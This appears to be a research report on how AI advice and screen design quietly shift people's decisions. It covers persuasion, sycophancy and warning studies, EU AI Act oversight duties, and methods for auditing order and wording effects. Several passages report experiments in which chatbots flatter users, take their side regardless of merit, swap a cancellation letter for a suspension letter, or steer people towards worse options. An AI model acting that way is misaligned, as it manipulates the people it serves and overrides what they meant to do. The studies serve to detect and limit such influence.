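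Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the speaker knows what led to the decision, though it doesn't prove that people have no idea what they chose. Presentation effects may be harder to notice than a swapped choice, because the recorded choice is the one the operator made.

An AI can also replace what a person meant to do. In one condition of an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), the AI substituted a suspension letter for a cancellation letter. Of 60 participants, 45 sent the substitute, and 34 of those then said that they wanted suspension. The other 11 sent the substitute but still said they wanted to cancel. The 34 may have missed the substitution, or they may have noticed it and changed their minds.

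### The bias blind spot

People who accept that such biases exist tend to think they are less affected than others. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, most people who had rated themselves better than average insisted their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the tendency to rate oneself too highly could have affected them.

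Pronin and Matthew Kugler later concluded that the blind spot arises partly because people judge other people's bias by their actions, but look for their own bias by examining their thoughts. A loan officer who hears that wording affects approvals may believe it of colleagues. But the officer may remember thinking only about the applicant's income and debts, and conclude that the wording had no effect on his or her own decision.

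### When AI advice changes decisions but not opinions of the AI

A September 2026 experiment suggests that an AI can influence people without increasing their trust in it, so they may lack even this indirect sign of its influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible and assigned the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of what would suit the participant.

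For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality, which the researchers varied separately, had no reliable effect.

| | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
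| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influence (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Seven other ratings, including trust in the AI and how right its advice seemed, showed no detectable change. An analysis the researchers added afterwards suggested any effect on six of the seven was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. That limit is loose, since the increase in felt influence was itself only 0.41. The personal arguments also did not change how far people's stated likelihood of investing moved towards the AI's view, so they may affect real investments less than the rankings suggest.

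Participants who heard personal arguments reported feeling more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the effect. But unlike most operators, they had recorded a ranking before the conversation and could see it on the screen beside the AI's. Anyone who changed their ranking could infer that the AI had influenced them, even without noticing the influence as it happened. They still couldn't know whether the same arguments without the personal details would have changed their minds.

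#### Writing assistants and feedback loops

An AI can also change people's opinions while they use it for something else. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side, but most of these participants described the suggestions as balanced and reasonable.

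Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,582 people to test whether people had simply learned good arguments from the assistant. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the change in people's attitudes, and most participants were again unaware of the bias and its influence.

An AI can learn a bias from people, amplify it, and make other people more biased. In experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2025, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The first participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with this AI, their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%.

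In a related task, Glickman and Sharot compared an accurate AI with a biased one. People said that the accurate AI had influenced them more, but the biased AI had worsened their judgements as much as the accurate one had improved them. People may have confused influence with usefulness. Some shoppers perhaps did the same when they ranked customer reviews above an AI summary that had changed their ratings more. Either way, asking people which AI had influenced them would have been a poor way to find the harmful one.

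### Whether it helps to tell people

Warning people about an unwanted influence on their judgement does not always remove it. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke wrote in 1994 that to correct such an influence, a person must know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgement. They reviewed earlier warnings and found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" (quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias*, 2010). Some warnings removed the influence completely, while others removed only part of it.

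People may learn from a warning that an influence exists but not how large it is. If the wording on the officer's screen raises approvals from 50 to 58 in every 100, and the officer corrects for an effect of 15, they will approve only 43, seven too few. An officer who correctly guesses eight still doesn't know which eight to reverse. Choosing eight of the 58 at random would catch about one approval caused by the wording and reject about seven applicants whose approval had nothing to do with it. Reversing the closest cases would probably work better, but the officer couldn't check whether it did.

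#### Warnings about flattering AI

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI that the researchers had instructed to take the person's side. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

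Both warnings reduced people's trust in the AI and made it seem less objective. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

The paper's title suggests a clearer contrast between perception and influence than the experiment found. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. Those effects are nearly the same size, so the results don't show that the warnings changed perceptions more than influence. The confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right also include reductions of about 0.2, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest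 effect worth caring about. The warnings may therefore have had a small benefit, but the experiment rules out a large one.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that warnings did not protect people from biased writing suggestions, whether the warning came before or after the task.

#### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

A warning can also change what people do without making them better at recognising manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. For example, it promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative.

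One group had no protection. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one also had to write an example of a manipulative message. For the other two groups, when a separate AI detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and asked a question to make the person think again. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Protection | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
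|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Dismissible warning | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning was significantly better than no protection. It did not differ significantly from the warning that required a reply, so the study doesn't show that requiring a reply did harm. With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real benefit from the lessons.

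All participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dismissible warning did not significantly increase flagging, or people's sense afterwards that manipulation had taken place. People may have seen no need to flag a message when the warning had already appeared. The warnings may also have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad. The compliance figures can't be used to check this, because they cover only manipulative suggestions.

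### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies partly on people being aware of automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

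The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised this approach in 2025. Article 14 places the duty mainly on the provider, but automation bias also depends on conditions the deployer controls, such as how much time each officer has per file. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

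The psychological evidence adds to this criticism, because officers can know that people rely too much on machines without knowing whether they themselves have done so in the case in front of them. The duty also refers only to automation bias, although officers can be equally unaware of the effects of wording or order.

Article 14 covers more than awareness. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This safeguard doesn't depend on either person noticing their own bias, though both could make the same mistake if they see the same display.

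Regulators still have time to define what awareness should mean in practice, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Training and forced reflection

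Training can do more than a warning if it gives people practice and feedback. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game that let players make biased judgements, showed them their errors and taught them how to avoid repeating them. The game reduced the biases it covered, including anchoring and the bias blind spot, by about 32% immediately afterwards and 24% at least eight weeks later. An instructional video had a smaller immediate effect.

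Such training can carry over to a new problem. In a 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, business students worked on a case that did not mention bias and had no obvious connection to their training. Those who had already completed it were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis.

Operators can also learn from seeing an AI fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The failures gave them a reason to check, but a loan officer wouldn't learn from such failures which wording raises approvals.

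Forced reflection makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, often by making them answer first. It can work even when nobody notices a bias. The trainee teachers, for example, resisted misleading advice better when they had already chosen a plan. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. They also cite a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such methods all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems.

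## Why the designer's tests miss it

Presentation effects should be easier for a designer to find than for an operator, because the designer can look at every version of a screen and at records of thousands of decisions. But designers usually test other things, such as whether the model is accurate or whether operators like the system, and a screen that shifts decisions can do well on all of these tests.

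### The model's accuracy without a user

The simplest test counts how many cases with known answers the model gets right. It can't detect a presentation effect because it involves no operator. The sepsis researchers first ran a test of this kind on past patients' records, then tested physicians.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can change when people use the model. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, name the conditions that might be relevant, and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or a trusted website.

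| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people with one, and the two groups chose the right action about equally often.

Accuracy fell during the conversations and again when people gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. People then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those people listed, so people were not much better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

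The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists. People named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring is less likely to explain the gap between people with and without a model, since both groups answered the same question in the same way.

#### Newer evidence

The models date from 2024, and no one appears to have directly replicated the study with newer ones. OpenAI says in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that its current models are significantly better than the one in the study. A better model might ask for missing details, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

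People with medical training may benefit more from these models than the public does. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew better than the public which details mattered. A much larger trial with the public, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, finished in July 2025. It compared a language model with a web search among 6,360 people, so its results could show whether the British findings hold elsewhere.

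#### When the test has its own presentation effects

The way a test of the model alone presents each case can also change the score. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of emergencies. The study also found that in borderline cases the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

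*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the figure for emergencies comes from just four written cases, each in 16 variants. The researchers ran the study's cases again with the same clinical facts but different wording and answer formats. In one asthma case, three models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to choose from fixed options, and 100% of the time when they could answer freely. A hospital that tests a model in one format and uses it in another may learn little about the advice its staff will get.

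### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so designers sometimes have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, instructing GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

The simulation showed that models do worse in conversation than alone, but a designer who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the problem. Accuracy at naming conditions fell by 34 percentage points with simulated patients and by at least 60 with real people.

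The simulation was even worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, while real people varied. The researchers also fitted a line to each model's results. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give a designer no reason to trust the simulation.

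Other comparisons suggest why simulated users do better than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the AI more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real people.

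*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated study of writing preferences with real people and found very different results, partly because people often settled for text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their own design widened the gap, so it may be smaller in other tasks.

Simulated users who sound human may still not behave like real people. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), researchers simulated people who consulted an AI while playing the board game Othello. Adding 14 real messages as examples raised the similarity in writing style between simulated and real players from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulation reproduced two behaviour patterns found in real players but not a third, which involved thinking aloud. The researchers therefore tested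 cause and effect by replaying real players' messages to the AI instead.

Testing presentation on simulated users is especially risky because order, wording and defaults can affect language models differently from people. In Cherep and colleagues' game, for example, four models seem to have accepted the default every time. A bank that tested its screens on such models might miss effects on its own officers while fixing others that occur only in the models.

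### Accuracy with the operator

Testing the operator and the AI together avoids these problems, but overall accuracy can still hide a change in the kind of errors people make. Suppose two investigators each judge 100 fraudulent and 100 honest insurance claims.

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Honest claims flagged | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

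Both are 80% accurate, but B falsely accuses half as many people again as A does.

#### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they say yes. It assumes that each claim gives the investigator an impression of how strong the evidence of fraud is. Fraudulent claims seem more suspicious on average, but some honest claims seem more suspicious than some fraudulent ones. The investigator flags a claim when the evidence seems stronger than some threshold.

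The hit rate, H, is the share of fraudulent claims that the investigator flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest claims that the investigator flags. The function Z converts each rate into a distance on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is 0.84 and Z(20%) is −0.84. The theory then uses two measures:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

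Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions from fraudulent and honest claims. The higher it is, the better the investigator can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the evidence threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way, negative for someone who says yes on weaker evidence, and positive for someone who requires stronger evidence.

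For A, d' = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.84) = 0. For B, Z(90%) is 1.28 and Z(30%) is −0.52, so d' is about 1.81 and c = −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.52) = −0.38. B is slightly better at telling the claims apart but flags a claim on less evidence.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect such shifts. If a new screen lowered A's threshold to −0.38 without changing d', A would flag 89 fraudulent claims and 32 honest ones. False accusations would rise by more than half, but accuracy would fall only from 80% to 78%. The insurer would need roughly 19,000 decisions, split between the old and new screens, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy, but only about 400 honest claims to detect the rise in false accusations.

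The mix of test cases matters too. If only 100 of every 1,000 real claims are fraudulent, A is still 80% accurate, but B's accuracy drops to 72%. B catches 10 more frauds than A and falsely accuses 90 more people. An insurer that tested both investigators on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims would not have expected this drop.

With this mix of claims, B's lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a fraud is more than nine times as bad as making a false accusation. The insurer can't judge this from accuracy alone, because accuracy counts both errors equally.

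#### Lower thresholds with similar accuracy

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller used this theory to compare ways of presenting AI help. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets contained words that misleadingly suggested a theme. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

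One of the five randomly assigned groups had no AI. Another saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. A third also saw an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was, and a fourth saw the recommendation and could use a tool to explore other interpretations. The last group, called hypothesis-driven, could explore the evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

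Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions. Thresholds did.

| AI help | Change in c compared with no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Exploration only (hypothesis-driven) | −0.09 | 0.137 |

People who saw a recommendation were therefore more willing to say that a theme was present. They also decided faster, averaging 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, compared with 48.5 seconds in the hypothesis-driven condition.

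Benk and Miller conclude that people keep their usual evidence threshold when they have no recommendation, but the evidence that removing a plain recommendation protects that threshold is weak. The hypothesis-driven group, which saw no recommendation, had a threshold similar to the no-AI group's. That doesn't show that it differed from the people who saw a recommendation. Its threshold was only 0.10 higher than that of people with a plain recommendation, and with groups of similar size the standard error is about 0.06, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.1.

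The same calculation gives stronger evidence about explanations. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation had a threshold 0.25 lower than the hypothesis-driven group, a difference of about four standard errors. Their threshold was also 0.15 lower than in the group that saw only the recommendation. Adding an explanation may therefore change how much evidence people require more than adding a recommendation alone does, though the explanation condition also showed uncertainty.

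Copying the AI can lower a person's c even if their standards haven't changed. Suppose people working alone say that a theme is present in 15% of puzzles, while the AI does so in 50%. Someone who copies the AI on one puzzle in five and otherwise decides as before will say yes 22% of the time, so their c will fall. Calculating c separately for the puzzles where the AI said yes and those where it said no would help distinguish copying from a general change in standards.

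It is also unclear whether the shift made decisions worse. People started with a threshold of 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say yes. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best threshold would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people closer to it. In forensic work, which inspired the task, a shift of this size could be harmful because a false match can implicate an innocent person.

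People with more knowledge of the task did not have different thresholds, so the researchers suggest that experts are just as susceptible. But to show that, they would need to compare how much a recommendation changed the thresholds of people with more and less knowledge. The participants were also all members of the public, so the experiment provides little evidence about forensic analysts.

### Agreement and satisfaction

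Designers often also measure how frequently operators agree with the AI. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and officers follow its advice on 80 of the 100, whichever of two screens they use.

| | Screen 1 | Screen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when the AI was right | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Followed when the AI was wrong | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
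| Correct decisions | 84% | 68% |

The agreement rate is the same, but officers using the second screen make twice as many mistakes.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that researchers should measure whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They found 22 studies that did this with objective measures. In 20 of these, people decided in stages, usually answering before they saw the AI's advice, so the results may not apply to a product that shows the advice immediately.

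Analyzing correct and incorrect advice separately can reveal a problem even when overall accuracy improves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% compared with 34%) but much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35% compared with 92%).

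The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer. Some may have decided that they did because they already found the answer convincing, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 12-point gain in accuracy would have had no reason to investigate.

Surveys of trust or satisfaction measure decisions even less directly. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have to. A designer who picks the screen users prefer may also pick the riskier one. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's answers followed fewer of its mistakes than those who saw the answers from the start, but they found the AI less useful.

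### When the display decides which cases enter the test

A designer can avoid artificial tasks by comparing decisions made with and without AI in everyday work. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Nora Eisemann and colleagues made this comparison for 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each radiologist could use either a viewer with AI support or ordinary software. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted the report from the AI viewer.

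Some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for examinations that the worklist already showed as normal, so 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group.

This is selection bias, meaning that the two groups differed before the AI could help. The difference of six percentage points mattered because radiologists found cancer in only 0.17 per 1,000 women whose examinations had the tag, compared with 14.2 per 1,000 others. If AI support had made no difference to the radiologists, this imbalance would still have produced detection rates of about 5.9 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group, and AI support would have seemed to reduce detection by 13%.

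#### How the researchers corrected the comparison

After radiologists' feedback revealed the problem, the researchers estimated each examination's propensity score, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the "normal" tag. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 minus its score, and each one in the control group by its score.

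Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 1,000 examinations with the tag and 1,000 without it. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged examinations and 30% of the untagged ones.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 800 × 0.2 = 160 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| Not tagged normal | 300 × 0.7 = 210 | 700 × 0.3 = 210 |

After weighting, both groups have the same mix of examinations. The method gives little weight to radiologists who nearly always used the same viewer, because they provide little basis for comparison.

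The correction made a large difference to the study's results.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back for tests, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back for tests, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, the estimated gain in detection rose from about 8% to 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. Before the correction, radiologists also seemed to call back 16% more women with AI support, probably because those who called back more women had also used the AI viewer more often. That difference disappeared after the correction.

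Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious in an untagged examination might have switched to other software with better tools for comparing images. That would have moved cancers into the control group and made AI support look less useful than it was. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero they expected, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

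#### A possible loss within the overall gain

The published counts also suggest that the "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among tagged examinations, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI made no confident prediction.

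This is weak evidence of automation bias, because the numbers are small and a radiologist who spotted a problem in a tagged examination might have switched viewers before submitting the report. Radiologists in the AI group also called back slightly more women with tagged examinations, which carelessness alone would not easily explain.

The viewer's other feature probably helped. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to reconsider. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The system showed the AI's assessment before the radiologist's judgment for some examinations and after it for others. Comparing the whole system with ordinary software can't separate the effects of showing it before and showing it after.

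### Design rules that nobody tests

Some presentation effects come from rules that designers consider good practice. Apple's machine learning design guidelines, for example, advise developers to list the most likely option first. This saves people time when the model is right, but they may also favour an option because it comes first. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues swapped Google's top two results without telling participants, who still clicked more often on whichever came first.

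The order in which an AI lists diagnoses could have a large effect on a doctor's decisions even if overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose an AI lists three diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients, and the one it rates most likely is correct for 600 of them. Doctors choose correctly 80% of the time when the diagnoses are in random order. Listing the most likely diagnosis first raises this to 88% when that diagnosis is right, but lowers it to 65% when another diagnosis on the list is right.

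| Wrong decisions | Random order | Likeliest first |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top diagnosis right (600 patients) | 120 | 72 |
| AI's top diagnosis wrong (400 patients) | 80 | 140 |
| Total | 200 | 212 |

In this invented example, overall accuracy changes by only about one percentage point. But doctors fail to correct the AI's top diagnosis in 140 cases instead of 80, which matters if the hospital relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

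If every list puts the most likely diagnosis first, the hospital can't tell from its records whether doctors chose that diagnosis for its position or its merits. The designer may even take its popularity as proof that the ranking works. If the system also learns from doctors' choices, it could rank a diagnosis higher because doctors chose it when it was first, and they would then choose it more often.

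Usability testing is unlikely to reveal the problem either. In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Zhao and Xu (2025) review international standards and guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft. They recommend interfaces that take little mental effort, and tests with a wide range of users to find barriers to use. A list with the most likely diagnosis first would probably do well in such a test, because doctors could use it quickly and easily. Zhao and Xu also recommend regular audits for bias in data, algorithms and decision-making, but an audit would find a position effect only if someone compared different orders of the list, ideally on more than one version of the screen.

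## How to find hidden bias in a system already in use

A bank that already uses an AI system has thousands of past files but usually only one version of the screen. The model is the easiest place to start, because the bank can test it on old files without affecting any applicant.

### Running the same case again

In a replay test, the bank runs the model again on a stored case after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. The bank needs the exact original input and the same model version and settings.

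Suppose the bank reruns 1,000 cases with two options reversed, and the model's answer changes in 120 of them. Some might have changed anyway, because many models vary a little from run to run. So the bank also reruns the same cases unchanged, and 40 answers change. The order accounts for about 120 − 40 = 80 changes, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way.

These totals don't show which 80 cases depend on the order. To find them, the bank could run each case five times in each order. If the model recommends the longer loan all five times in one order and the shorter loan all five times in the other, the order decides the answer. If it splits three to two in both orders, the case is a close call. The bank should also check which position the model favours. With two options, if the answer changes when the order is reversed, the model picked the same position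 both times, so the bank can count how often that was the first position and how often it was the last.

In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) ran a test of this kind, collecting 1,638,000 decisions from 12 models, including Jev, on questions that test for social stereotypes. For most of the models, they also repeated the test with the unaltered cases in shuffled order, which changed only 0.52% of answers. The table shows how often answers to three-option questions changed when the first two options swapped places. The ranges cover 11 categories of question.

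| Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0.1–2.1% |
| Clef | 5.4–9.5% |
| Laya | 22.2–32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 18–27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 40.2–67.2% |

Von's design makes it ignore the order of such options, so order effects of this kind are avoidable. The researchers did not repeat the unaltered test for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, so random variation may explain some of its changes.

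An auditor should also report results for each order separately when the model answers a yes-or-no question. The researchers showed each model two sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning said yes almost every time, so it was nearly always right when the stereotypical sentence came first and nearly always wrong when it came second. Its average accuracy over both orders was about 50%, which looks neutral despite the model's bias toward yes.

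The labels beside the options can also affect which one is chosen. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the letters but left the options in place, Laya chose the same text 91.3% of the time. The rate fell to 77.8% when they replaced the letters with the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown".

An auditor should also compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, because bias can shift them without changing the answer it chooses. Jev declined to choose on 99.5% of the questions that gave too little information to answer. But on one of these, about whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 64% to declining, 36% to the judge and 0% to the cook.

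#### Which orders to try

Two options can be reordered in only one way, but six can be reordered in 719 ways. Auditors often try only the rotations, which for three options are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option then appears once in each position, but if you treat each list as a circle, B always follows A, C follows B, and A follows C. A model could recommend one loan for all three of these orders and a different loan for the three that run in the opposite direction (CBA, BAC and ACB). It would pass the test because it would give the same answer in every rotation.

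*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) measured this blind spot in seven models. With six options, rotations missed 5% to 14% of the variation that option order caused in the models' probabilities. A set of orders called a Williams square missed only 2% to 9% with the same number of runs. For four options, one such set is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each option still appears once in each position, but the set also includes the reverse of every order.

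Designers sometimes try to remove an order effect by averaging the model's answers over several orders. If they average over rotations and then check the result with rotations, they can't detect any effect that remains. Averaging also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from AI judges that rated each item ten times in balanced orders and ten times in one fixed order. The balanced scores agreed detectably better with people's scores in eight of 12 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive.

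Replay does not test how people get from what they see on the screen to a decision. For example, loan officers may favour the first loan on a list even if the model that supplied the list ignores order. When a test uses rewording, someone also needs to check that both versions have the same content.

### Varying what operators see

To measure how the display affects its officers' decisions, the bank has to vary what they see. For each new file, the software can pick a display at random and record which one it showed. It might show one suggested loan or three, or the same three loans in a different order. Random assignment makes the groups of applicants equivalent on average. If officers choose a loan 62% of the time when it is first on the list and 54% when it is last, the 8-point difference is due to position, apart from chance. The bank can also vary two features independently to test whether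 they interact, though that may take far more files.

Hospitals already run such tests. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build them into electronic health records. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes two at NYU Langone Health in New York. In one, staff saw either the existing flu vaccination alert or a version with revised text. The new text alone hardly changed how often the alert appeared. The hospital then removed the button for dismissing the alert and stopped showing the alert in areas where patients undergo procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and staff ordered vaccinations as often as before.

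The other test compared reminders about helping patients to stop smoking. They emphasised either payment, evidence about quality of care, or what the institution expected. The hospital assigned each wording to whole outpatient practices instead of individual patients. This makes colleagues less likely to see and discuss different versions, but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

Randomising presentation in the live system gives the most direct evidence of its effect, but a short test can still mislead if the model learns from operators' choices. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a two-month field experiment in which the algorithm's learning outweighed and even reversed the intended effect of a change. A bank should keep the model fixed during the test or run the test long enough to include the model's adaptation.

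### Withholding the advice

To find out what officers would have done without the AI, the bank needs a random share of cases in which officers decide without the AI's advice or record a decision before seeing it. Comparing two displays can't show this. If officers also list the options they would consider, the bank can check whether the AI's lists leave out good ones.

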